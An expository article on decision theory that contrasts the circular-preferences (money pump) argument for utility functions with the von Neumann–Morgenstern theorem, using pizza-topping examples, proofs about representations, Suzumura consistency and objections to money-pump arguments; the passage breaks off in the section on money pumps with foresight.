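# The circular-preferences argument for utility functions and how it differs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

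## Preferences, rankings and utility functions

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options. It starts from an agent's preferences, which are judgments that one option is better than another. A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. Much of economics and the philosophy of rational choice relies on utility functions, but not every set of preferences has one.

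A pizzeria sells onion, pineapple and mushroom slices to two customers, Beth and Carl. Beth prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and onion to mushroom. Carl shares her first two preferences but prefers mushroom to onion, so his preferences run in a circle. His tastes come from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for onion, pineapple and mushroom describe Beth's preferences, but no scores can describe Carl's. A seller who knows Carl's tastes can get him to pay a penny for a series of swaps that ends with the slice he started with.

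That is the circular-preferences argument, and its options are certain, since the agent knows which slice it would get. People often mistake it for the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The VNM theorem concerns gambles, assumes much more about the agent, and concludes that the agent ranks gambles by their average utility.

The confusion appears in a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a post there, credited the circular-preferences argument with showing that preferences under certainty should have a utility function. A reader cited the VNM axioms and objected that transitive preferences can also lack one. The post's author replied that the argument "is not the VNM utility theorem" and reaches a different conclusion using weaker assumptions. They disagreed partly because they meant different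 things by "utility function".

### Comparing two options

A preference is an agent's comparison of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts preferences with words like "good", which evaluate one thing at a time, and with impersonal claims that one thing is better than another. The description of each option has to include whatever matters to the agent. In the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the author has no preference between just "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", but does have one when the description adds breakfast cereal at 7 a.m. or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

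The basic relation is weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that the agent considers x at least as good as y. A commuter who weakly prefers the train to the bus may think the train is better or think the two are equally good. ("No worse than" is looser, because someone with no view on how the two compare could also say it.) The other relations are defined by asking both whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x.

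| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Relation | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference, x ≻ y | Coffee rather than tea at breakfast |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference, x ~ y | Two cartons of the same milk from the same shelf |
| No | No | Preferential gap | Two job offers, one better paid and one nearer to family, which the person has not managed to weigh against each other |

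Indifference and a preferential gap can look alike to an observer, because the agent may shrug in both cases. But the shopper has compared the cartons of milk and found them equal, whereas the job-seeker has reached no verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that more knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, those that the agent could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close, because the agent cannot compare the options' advantages. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

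### Ranking a whole set

Two conditions turn a collection of pairwise comparisons into a ranking. *Completeness* rules out preferential gaps by requiring that, for any x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Most choices don't require this much. Someone who prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can choose A without working out how the other four compare.

*Transitivity* is the condition that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. It implies that strict preference is also transitive. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Transitivity gives x ≽ z. If z ≽ x also held, then z ≽ x and x ≽ y would give z ≽ y, which contradicts y ≻ z. So z ≽ x fails, and x ≻ z.

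A *cycle* is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, like Carl's. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a traveller, Maurice, whose cycle is at least understandable. He would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly.

A *weak cycle* is a chain of weak preferences that returns to its start and has at least one strict step. The standard example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each of the others has one more grain than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she strictly prefers the first cup to the last. The 999 steps of indifference from the last cup back to the first,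 followed by the strict preference for the first over the last, form a weak cycle. She has no strict cycle, because all her strict preferences favour less sugar.

Transitivity rules out both kinds of cycle. If x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ and xₙ ≻ x₁, transitivity implies x₁ ≽ xₙ, which contradicts the strict preference for xₙ over x₁. The converse, that preferences without such cycles are transitive, requires completeness. If an agent with complete preferences violates transitivity, then for some x, y and z we have x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z. Completeness then implies z ≻ x, which creates a weak cycle. An agent with incomplete preferences can violate transitivity without creating a cycle, by having x ≽ y and y ≽ z without ranking x against z.

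### Numbers that stand for a ranking

A utility function assigns numbers to options in order of preference. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, putting better ones on higher rows and options between which she is indifferent on the same row. If her preferences are complete, every option has a row, and if they are also transitive, no option needs more than one. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is then a utility function.

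This procedure does not measure pleasure. Some early utilitarians thought of utility as a sensation with an intensity and a duration, and the word still suggests this. In modern usage, Jill chooses a banana over an apple because she prefers it, and the banana's higher utility records that preference rather than explaining her choice. Calling her a utility maximiser likewise means only that she does not rank any available option above the one she takes. Yudkowsky also warns in his essay that the mathematics does not establish a separate thing called utility that people ought to pursue instead of what they already wanted.

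A utility function can represent preferences in two senses, and the dispute on LessWrong depended partly on the difference between them. An *exact representation* is a function u such that x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y), so u ranks every pair just as the agent does. A *one-way representation* only requires that u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, so u may also rank pairs that the agent does not.

A third customer, Dana, strictly prefers onion to mushroom and has not ranked pineapple against either. The numbers 3 for onion, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom are a one-way representation of her preferences, because the only requirement is that onion's number be higher than mushroom's. Pineapple could have any number. Dana's preferences have no exact representation. Whatever numbers we pick, either onion's is at least as high as pineapple's or the reverse, and an exact representation would turn that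 comparison into a ranking Dana hasn't made. The same reasoning applies to any agent with a gap in their preferences. The coffee drinker's preferences are complete but not transitive, and they also have a one-way representation, which assigns each cup the negative of its number of grains.

*The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* seems to use something like the one-way standard. It argues that if a missing preference means "I don't know", it seems natural to let the function rank that pair any way, so a gap may make the function non-unique but doesn't prevent it from existing. The objecting reader apparently wanted an exact representation, which a single gap rules out. Each is right about one sense of the term. In the looser sense, however, nobody can recover Dana's preferences from her numbers. Someone who saw the 3 and the 2 would infer that she prefers onion to pineapple, but she has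 no such preference.

### What the numbers leave out

Beth's scores of 3, 2 and 1 could just as well have been 100, 2 and 1. Both lists put onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last, and her preferences among the three slices consist only of that ranking. Collins makes the same point in teaching notes on behavioural economics, scoring a banana, an orange and an apple at 3, 2 and 1, and then at 300, 2 and 1.

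Let u be an exact representation and let f be any increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) does, so the transformed numbers represent the same preferences. Conversely, any two exact representations of the same ranking differ only by an increasing transformation. When only the order of the numbers carries meaning, they are called *ordinal utilities*.

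Many natural-sounding claims about utility therefore have no content under certainty. Onion has one and a half times the utility of pineapple on Beth's first list and fifty times on her second, and neither ratio is a fact about Beth. Whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another similarly depends on the units, since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. But the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 in either unit. Measurement theorists call this an interval scale, meaning that the zero and the unit are conventional but comparisons of differences are not. Ordinal utility does not support even comparisons of differences. The steps from mushroom to pineapple and from pineapple to onion are equal on Beth's first list, but on her second the step from pineapple to onion is 98 times as large as the other.

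This matters only when Beth has to choose between gambles. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as onion with probability 1/2 and mushroom with probability 1/2. A sure option is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Suppose Beth must choose between a slice of pineapple and a coin flip between onion and mushroom. If onion, pineapple and mushroom score 3, 2 and 1, the flip averages 2, the same as pineapple. With scores of 100, 2 and 1 it averages 50.5 and beats pineapple, and with 3, 2.9 and 1 it averages 2 and loses. All three sets of scores correctly describe how she ranks the slices, so that ranking doesn't determine what she should do about the flip. Two people who rank the slices identically can disagree about the flip without either being inconsistent. The VNM axioms are conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries.

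### How economists lost measured utility and recovered it

Utility was originally thought of as a quantity of subjective value. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, traces this idea to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 Bernoulli proposed that each addition to a person's wealth is worth less to them than the one before, and that people should judge a gamble by its average subjective value rather than the average amount of money it yields. On his view, someone may sensibly refuse an even chance of gaining $21,000 or losing $20,000, even though the average gain is $500. In the second half of the nineteenth century, economists such as Jevons, Walras and Marshall built their theory of the consumer on diminishing marginal utility. Their theory did not involve gambles. Most of its adherents regarded utility as a psychological magnitude, though they disagreed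 about how precisely it could be measured.

The ordinalists stopped treating utility as a magnitude. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should study only the order of a person's preferences. Hicks and Allen went further in 1934 and wanted to remove measured utility from economics altogether. This ruled out Bernoulli's rule for gambles, which averages utilities, because an average has no meaning when only the order of the numbers does. A few economists of the 1920s and 1930s, among them Ragnar Frisch and Oskar Lange, tried to restore measurement by asking people to compare strengths of preference. If your preference for $100 over $40 is as strong as your preference for $40 over nothing, then the utility of $40 is halfway between the other two. This gives an interval scale, but it relies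 on judgments of intensity, which a strict ordinalist who accepted only choices as evidence had no reason to accept.

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a way to derive utilities from choices alone, using choices under uncertainty. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he first identified propositions that the agent does not care about either way and thinks as likely to be true as not. He then used these as a kind of fair coin to measure how strongly the agent prefers one prospect to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern arrived at a simpler version in 1944, with lotteries whose probabilities are given from the start. Suppose Beth's utility is 1 for onion and 0 for mushroom. If she is indifferent between a slice of pineapple and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of onion and a 20 per cent chance of mushroom, her utility for pineapple is 0.8. The zero and the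 unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but once they are fixed, Beth's preferences determine the utility of pineapple.

Numerical utility had returned, but with a different meaning than in the nineteenth century. Bernoulli's successors started with quantities of utility and used them to explain preferences. Here the numbers are derived from preferences, and the 0.8 records the gamble that Beth would accept in exchange for her pineapple. The method fails if an agent ranks pineapple between the other two slices but prefers it to every lottery between them, however good the odds of onion, because no lottery then leaves the agent indifferent and so gives pineapple a number.

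## How the circular-preferences argument works

People cite Carl, who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, as a reason to think that agents should have utility functions. The argument combines three claims:

- If an agent's preferences contain a cycle, no utility function fits them.
- If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, they contain a cycle.
- A cycle is a defect in the agent's preferences.

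The claims about utility functions are mathematical, so a proof or counterexample can settle them once we define "fits", but whether a cycle is a defect is a question about rationality.

The argument for utility functions depends on the claim that any agent without a utility function has circular preferences. If that is true and circular preferences are a defect, then every agent without a utility function has a defect. The converse, that an agent with circular preferences has no utility function, is easier to prove but supports the argument less. It implies that Carl, whose preferences are circular, has no utility function, but someone else might lack one without having circular preferences, and so have nothing to correct.

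In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses most of the pizza discussion to argue that a cycle is a defect, which he supports with the series of swaps that costs Carl a penny. He asserts in one sentence, without a derivation, that no scores fit the three preferences. He doesn't claim there that a missing utility function implies a cycle. He does say that any consistent ordering of the toppings would keep a person from paying to go in circles, but it doesn't follow that people without such an ordering go in circles.

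His conclusion does assert a converse, though for expected utility rather than for rankings of pizza. If your behaviour doesn't fit the mathematics, he writes, you "must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". He adds in a footnote that mathematicians wouldn't count anything in the essay as a proof. Arbital's companion article, *Coherence theorems*, states a converse for ordinary preferences, but only as a theorem that one might be able to prove. It says that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent overall ordering must be following a strategy that is worse than some other available strategy. Any proof along the lines of the pizza example has to show that the lack of an ordering implies a cycle, and whether it does depends on which sense of "utility function" we use.

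### Why no utility function fits a cycle

Suppose A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, and suppose that u is a one-way representation, which gives the preferred option in each pair the higher number. Then

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

It follows that u(A) > u(A), but no number is greater than itself, so no such u exists. A longer cycle leads to the same contradiction. The proof also rules out exact representations, because every exact representation is also one-way. If x ≻ y, then y ≽ x is false, so in an exact representation u(y) ≥ u(x) is also false, and therefore u(x) > u(y).

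The proof uses only the preferences in the cycle, so Carl's preferences need not be complete. He may have no opinion about ham or olives, and the menu could contain infinitely many other toppings. The only facts about numbers the proof uses are that "greater than" is transitive and that nothing is greater than itself. Letter grades and words in dictionary order also have both properties, so Carl's preferences don't fit those scales either. Some infinite rankings that can't be represented by real numbers do fit another ordered scale, but a cycle doesn't fit any.

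A cycle can result from a sensible procedure. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, imagines someone comparing three universities on three criteria of roughly equal importance:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research output | A | B | C |
| Teaching output | B | C | A |
| External impact | C | A | B |

Given two universities, this person prefers the one that does better on most of the criteria. A beats B on research and impact, B beats C on research and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and impact. A utility function can represent each criterion alone, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, but no utility function can represent the combined preferences. The cycle comes from the way the person combines the criteria. If the person instead added up each university's three scores, every university would total 6, and the person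 would be indifferent among them.

### Why a missing utility function implies a cycle

Conversely, if there are finitely many options and an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, a one-way representation of those preferences exists.

A descending chain from x is a sequence x ≻ x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ …, and its length is the number of ≻ signs in it. No option can appear twice in a descending chain, because the part of the chain between its two appearances would be a cycle. With n options, no chain can be longer than n − 1, so each option has a longest chain. Let u(x) be the length of the longest descending chain from x, or 0 if the agent does not prefer x to any other option.

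If x ≻ y, putting x in front of a longest descending chain from y gives a descending chain from x with one more step, so u(x) ≥ u(y) + 1. Therefore u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, as a one-way representation requires.

Suppose an agent has five options and the preferences a ≻ b, b ≻ c, d ≻ c and d ≻ e, and has not ranked the other six pairs. The longest chain from a is a ≻ b ≻ c, which has two steps, so u(a) = 2. The longest chains from b and d have one step, so u(b) = u(d) = 1. No chain descends from c or e, so u(c) = u(e) = 0.

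*A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri, 2002) works from the top down instead. The top layer contains every option to which the agent prefers no other option. We remove those options, form the next layer from the remaining ones in the same way, and repeat until none remain. Each option then gets the number of its layer, counting up from 1 at the lowest layer. In the example, the top layer is a and d, the next is b and e, and the lowest is c.

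| Option | Longest descending chain | Number by chain length | Number by Lahiri's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a ≻ b ≻ c | 2 | 3 |
| b | b ≻ c | 1 | 2 |
| c | None | 0 | 1 |
| d | d ≻ c or d ≻ e | 1 | 3 |
| e | None | 0 | 2 |

Both columns respect all four preferences, but they differ on pairs the agent has not ranked. Chain length puts a above d, while the layers give them the same number. A third representation could give d the number 10 and put it above everything else. Of the six unranked pairs, only a and c have the same order in every one-way representation, because u(a) > u(b) > u(c) in each.

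The numbers are still useful for making choices. If the agent picks the available option with the highest number, it never passes over an option that it prefers, because a preferred option would have a higher number. Gorno and Monteiro (2025) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that this makes one-way representations attractive when preferences are incomplete.

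Maximising the numbers can leave out acceptable choices. The agent prefers no option to d, but maximising chain length over all five options selects only a. Maximising Lahiri's numbers selects both a and d. No single function, however, can select exactly the acceptable options from every menu. When only a and d are available, both are acceptable, so the function would have to give them equal numbers. The same is true of b and d. That would give a and b equal numbers, but the agent strictly prefers a to b.

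Lahiri's method works only if there is always an option for the next layer. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, prove that there is one whenever there are finitely many options and the preferences have no cycle. An agent can start at any option and keep moving to one it prefers for as long as there is one. This path never returns to an earlier option, since that would complete a cycle, so with finitely many options it must end at one to which the agent prefers nothing. Carl's path never ends, because whichever slice he considers, he prefers another. Nurmi says that for this reason we cannot describe someone with such preferences as choosing the option of greatest value.

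With infinitely many options, this proof can fail even though a utility function exists. Suppose an agent can have any whole number of dollars, including debts of any size, and always prefers more. A descending chain from $5 can run through $4, $3 and so on without end, so $5 has no longest chain. The number of dollars is a utility function, but we need a different method to find it.

### What an exact representation requires

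A utility function that represents an agent's preferences exactly must match every comparison, including indifference. On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

Suppose first that u is an exact representation. Then the agent's preferences are complete, because a single gap rules out an exact representation, as it did for Dana. They are also transitive, because if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z), so x ≽ z. This half of the proof doesn't require a finite set.

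For the other half, the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Theory of Choice* define u(x) as the number of options y, including x itself, such that x ≽ y. The notes leave the reader to check that u represents the preferences, which takes two cases.

If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. The count for x is therefore no lower than the count for y, so u(x) ≥ u(y).

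If x ≽ y is false, then y ≻ x by completeness. Everything that counts towards x's total also counts towards y's, by transitivity. But y counts towards its own total and not towards x's, so u(y) > u(x). So u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y.

For Beth, who ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last, the count gives 3, 2 and 1, the same scores as before. The count fails for Carl because his preferences are intransitive. He considers each slice at least as good as itself and one other, so every slice scores 2, even though he strictly prefers one slice in every pair. It also fails for Dana, because her preferences are incomplete. She strictly prefers onion to mushroom and has not ranked pineapple, so onion scores 2 and the others score 1 each. This puts onion above pineapple, a comparison she hasn't made.

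Three toppings allow thirteen complete and transitive rankings. Six have no ties. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* mentions these six and says in a footnote that there are more if a person can be indifferent. Another six have a tie between two toppings, with the third either above or below them, and the last has all three tied.

Under certainty, completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function when the set of options is finite. MIT OpenCourseWare extends this result to countable sets, whose options we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Nurmi states the result without limiting the number of options, but larger sets need a further condition.

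### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Discussions of utility functions often treat "intransitive" and "circular" as the same thing. Nurmi, for example, describes a cycle and then introduces transitivity as the condition that would prevent it. Transitivity does prevent cycles, but it also excludes preferences that have no cycle. Suppose an agent has a ≻ b and b ≻ c. Whether its preferences are transitive depends on how it compares a with c, and there are four possibilities:

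| Comparison of a and c | Transitive? | Cycle | One-way representation? | Exact representation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ c | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Preferential gap | No | None | Yes | No |
| a ~ c | No | Weak cycle only | Yes | No |
| c ≻ a | No | Strict cycle | No | No |

Assigning the numbers 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c gives a one-way representation in every row but the last. In the row with the gap, the agent's preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle, because no preference leads from c back to a. In the row with indifference, c ≽ a, a ≻ b and b ≻ c form a weak cycle, but the only strict preferences are a ≻ b and b ≻ c, which don't form a cycle.

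These two rows differ because of completeness. If complete preferences include x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z, then z ≻ x, which creates a weak cycle. Incomplete preferences may leave x and z unranked.

Even with complete preferences, the cycle doesn't have to be strict at every step. The step z ≻ x is strict, but x ≽ y and y ≽ z may both be indifferences, as they are for the coffee drinker, whose only cycles are weak. An argument that only strict cycles are defects therefore gives no reason to think her preferences are defective.

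If an agent has no gaps and no ties between different options, every violation of transitivity is a strict cycle of three. When x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z, all three preferences are strict, so x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x. Checking every group of three is therefore enough to find out whether the agent has any cycle among a thousand toppings. With gaps, a longer cycle can exist without a shorter one. If an agent has a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a but has not ranked a against c or b against d, no group of three contains a cycle.

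Yudkowsky's example belongs to this special case, since the person in it has a strict preference between every two toppings. In this case, no utility function exists exactly when preferences are intransitive, which happens exactly when they contain a strict cycle. It also makes no difference whether the representation must be exact or only one-way. The example doesn't show that these conditions can differ when an agent is indifferent between some options or can't compare them.

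### Suzumura's consistency condition

In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition stronger than the absence of strict cycles but weaker than transitivity. An agent's preferences satisfy *Suzumura consistency* if they contain no weak cycles, meaning that whenever x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ, the agent does not have xₙ ≻ x₁. This also excludes strict cycles, since they are weak cycles too. The condition allows gaps and the intransitivity that results from them, as when an agent has a ≻ b and b ≻ c but has not ranked a against c.

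Suzumura proved that preferences satisfy this condition if and only if some complete and transitive ranking agrees with them. A ranking agrees with an agent's preferences if it keeps every weak and strict preference, though it may add comparisons.

One direction of the proof starts with a transitive ranking that keeps all the agent's preferences. Any weak cycle in those preferences would also be in the ranking. But a transitive ranking contains no weak cycles, so the agent's preferences contain none either.

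To prove the other direction, we start with consistent preferences and build the ranking in two stages. Bossert and Suzumura prove this for sets of any size, and the proof for a finite set needs no advanced mathematics.

1. Wherever a chain of weak preferences leads from x to z, add x ≽ z if the agent doesn't already have it. The enlarged preferences are transitive, and every strict preference is still strict. To turn x ≻ y into indifference, we would have to add y ≽ x, which requires a chain of weak preferences from y to x. That chain and x ≻ y would form a weak cycle.
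2. Choose any two options p and q that remain unranked, and put p above q. To keep the preferences transitive, put everything that is at least as good as p above everything that q is at least as good as. This cannot disturb an existing preference. Suppose it put x above y although the agent already had y ≽ x. Then q ≽ y, y ≽ x and x ≽ p would give q ≽ p, but p and q were unranked. Repeat this step until no gaps remain.

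Dana's only preference is onion over mushroom, so the first stage adds nothing. In the second stage we could put pineapple above onion, which also puts it above mushroom and gives the ranking pineapple, onion, mushroom. We could instead put onion above pineapple, and then rank pineapple and mushroom in either order. The theorem guarantees that at least one ranking exists, but doesn't show which one is Dana's true ranking.

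We get a utility function from the completed ranking by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as. This function also gives equal numbers to options between which the agent is indifferent, which a one-way representation doesn't have to do. Gorno and Monteiro call a utility function with this extra property a Richter–Peleg representation. Preferences that have one must be Suzumura consistent, because the numbers never rise along a chain x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ. So u(x₁) ≥ u(xₙ), whereas xₙ ≻ x₁ would require u(xₙ) > u(x₁).

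On a finite set, a one-way representation exists if and only if there are no strict cycles, and one that also respects indifference exists if and only if there are no weak cycles. An exact representation requires that there be no weak cycles and no gaps.

The three pizza toppings show how much these standards differ. Each of the three pairs of toppings can stand in four relations (a strict preference in either direction, indifference or a gap), which makes 4³ = 64 possible sets of preferences. Only two of them, Carl's and its reverse, contain a strict cycle, and the other 62 have a one-way representation. Of those 62, 12 contain a weak cycle and the remaining 50 satisfy Suzumura consistency. Only 13 of the 64 have an exact representation. The other 51 don't, and 49 of those contain no strict cycle. So the claim that a missing utility function implies a cycle is always true if "utility function"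 means a one-way representation, but usually false if it means an exact one.

For complete preferences, Suzumura consistency and transitivity are equivalent, since every violation of transitivity then creates a weak cycle. For incomplete preferences, consistency is weaker than transitivity. Bossert and Suzumura call it the weakest condition that guarantees an agreeing ranking. Quasi-transitivity, which requires only strict preference to be transitive, neither implies consistency nor follows from it. The coffee drinker's strict preferences are transitive, but she has a weak cycle. The agent with a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a gap between a and c satisfies consistency, but its strict preferences are not transitive. In *Expected utility without full transitivity*, Bossert and Suzumura (2014) defend consistency by pointing out that neither quasi-transitivity nor the absence of strict cycles separates the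 preferences that a ranking can complete from those that it cannot.

Carl considers onion at least as good as pineapple, pineapple at least as good as mushroom, and mushroom at least as good as onion. If he keeps all three judgments, a strict preference between any two of the slices would make his preferences circular. He can therefore become consistent by adding preferences only if they make him indifferent among all three slices. Otherwise, he has to withdraw one of his original judgments.

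Gorno and Monteiro say that consistency suits cases in which we know only part of an underlying ranking, perhaps because we observed only some of a person's comparisons, but not cases in which people have trouble telling similar options apart. Bossert and Suzumura use the coffee drinker to argue that transitivity is often too strong, but she also violates consistency, the condition they prefer, because her preferences are complete. She would satisfy it if she had no view on how neighbouring cups compare, rather than judging them equally good. An observer who cannot tell whether she is indifferent or has no view therefore cannot tell whether her preferences are consistent.

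## Why a cycle is held to be a defect

Carl's preferences are usually called defective because a seller who knows them can take his money and give him nothing in return. The lack of a utility function doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with his preferences.

Suppose Carl is holding a slice of onion pizza, and the seller makes him three offers, one after another.

| Offer | Carl gives up | Carl gets | Why he accepts |
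|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onion | Mushroom | He prefers mushroom to onion |
| 2 | Mushroom | Pineapple | He prefers pineapple to mushroom |
| 3 | Pineapple and a penny | Onion | He prefers onion to pineapple, even at the cost of a penny |

Carl has an onion slice again and a penny less. His preferences are the same as before, so the seller can repeat the trades, and a hundred rounds cost Carl a dollar. This series of trades is called a money pump.

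In 1955 Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes imagined a Mr. S. who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. Levy (2014) quotes the passage in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. In it, the department head takes $25 from Mr. S. for the associate post and another $25 for the full professorship, then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor. According to Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the three credited the example to Norman Dalkey, and the term "money pump" dates only from 1965. He also doubts that they meant the example as people now read it. They may only have wanted to show that Mr. S. would regret whichever post he chose.

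Inferring a defect in Carl's preferences from his lost penny requires four assumptions, all of which critics have attacked. The onion slice at the end must be the same option as the onion slice at the start. Carl must be willing to pay something, however little, for a slice he prefers. He must take each offer without thinking about the next one. And the loss must count against him by his own standards, not just by the seller's or ours.

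### Whether it is the same option

A cycle in someone's preferences is held to be a defect because acting on it can mean paying repeatedly to end up where she started. Suppose a tourist in Leeds prefers York to Leeds, Hull to York, and Leeds to Hull. She buys three train tickets and is back in Leeds by evening. If she cares only about which city she is in, she has wasted three fares. But if she also enjoys train travel, the fares bought her a day of it. She then prefers a day on trains that ends in Leeds to a day in a Leeds hotel room, and that preference isn't circular. Someone who saw only her tickets couldn't tell whether she cared only about the cities or also enjoyed the travel.

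We can make a cycle disappear from any behaviour by treating each option as a complete history of everything the agent does and everything that happens to it. We give 1 to each history in which the agent acts, at every point, as it in fact would, and 0 to every other history. The agent's behaviour always gets the higher number, so it fits this utility function. Carl's three swaps and lost penny fit such a function too. If we may describe options this finely, the claim that an agent has a utility function excludes no behaviour.

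This makes the argument empty if its conclusion is about behaviour alone, unless we first fix what the options are. If they are slices of pizza, having a utility function is a real restriction, which Beth satisfies and Carl does not. But it is hard to say why the options should be slices rather than histories, because Carl can always answer that onion-instead-of-pineapple and onion-instead-of-mushroom are different things to him.

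Sometimes that answer is a good one. Maurice, the traveller with circular preferences, thinks it cowardly to stay at home only when he has turned down the mountains. If we count staying at home as two options, he ranks them like this:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ the mountains ≻ home instead of the mountains.

This has no cycle. The case comes from the philosopher John Broome, who argues, as Levy explains, that we cannot treat every apparent cycle this way, because then nobody could violate the ban on cycles.

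Broome's rule, as Gustafsson reports it, is to distinguish two outcomes if and only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. A person may reasonably care about being a coward, so outcomes that differ in that respect are distinct. If two onion slices differ only in what Carl turned down to get them, it is presumably irrational for him to prefer one to the other, so they are the same option. Gustafsson changes the rule slightly, so that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He does this because some outcomes may be so unlike each other that a rational person would have to leave them unranked. Broome's rule would treat these obviously different outcomes as the same, since no preference between them is permissible.

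Both rules have the drawback of making the argument depend on a view about what people may reasonably care about, which isn't part of the mathematics. Gustafsson acknowledges that such restrictions depart from a purely formal decision theory.

The VNM theorem requires the same decision, because it concerns lotteries over outcomes and someone has to say what the outcomes are. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. An agent that appears to violate a VNM axiom can reply, as Carl can, that we have described its outcomes too coarsely. The need for this decision therefore isn't a reason to prefer one result to the other.

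### What a preference is worth

The argument works only if Carl will give something up for each trade. It therefore assumes that if he prefers one slice to another, he would still choose a slightly worse version of it over the other. Gustafsson calls this *unidimensional continuity of preference*. It differs from VNM continuity, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. If Carl doesn't care about pennies, giving them away isn't irrational, so the seller should instead ask for something he would rather keep, such as a bit of crust or five minutes of his time.

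Suppose the penny is the smallest coin, and Carl's preference for onion over pineapple isn't worth a whole penny to him. Gustafsson proposes charging him a chance of having to pay a penny instead. For example, the seller might offer the onion slice with a one-in-fifty risk of having to pay. The seller would collect money only occasionally but would never lose any. This repair works, but the argument then involves preferences about gambles as well as certain options.

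A customer might have Carl's tastes among slices at the same price but put money strictly first, so that no topping is worth even a small risk of losing a penny. The seller can't exploit him unless he also cares about something else, and cares about it less than toppings. The margin assumption classifies his preferences as irrational. But Beth could also put money strictly first, and she would then violate the assumption without having a cycle. So the assumption excludes more than cycles, and someone who sees nothing wrong with Beth's priorities has a reason to doubt it.

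### Looking ahead

Carl accepted the swap from onion to mushroom without considering any later choices. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects to this, although Carl lacks foresight more than memory. Gustafsson accepts that the three-offer version isn't very convincing. Losing money to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality, so in a fair test Carl knows the whole series of offers in advance.

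He can then reason from the last offer back to the first, which decision theorists call *backward induction*. If he reaches the third offer, he will pay a penny to swap pineapple for onion. So if he accepts pineapple at the second offer, he will end up with onion less a penny, and if he refuses, he will keep mushroom. He prefers mushroom to onion, and presumably also to onion less a penny, so he will refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with mushroom instead of onion. He accepts it, refuses the second, and leaves with a slice he prefers to the one he came with, while the seller makes no money.

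Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered this with a more persistent seller. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give a simplified version, still with three rounds. The seller repeats any offer Carl refuses and moves on to the next swap only when Carl accepts. In the last round, Carl will accept whichever swap is offered, because each one gives him a slice he prefers.

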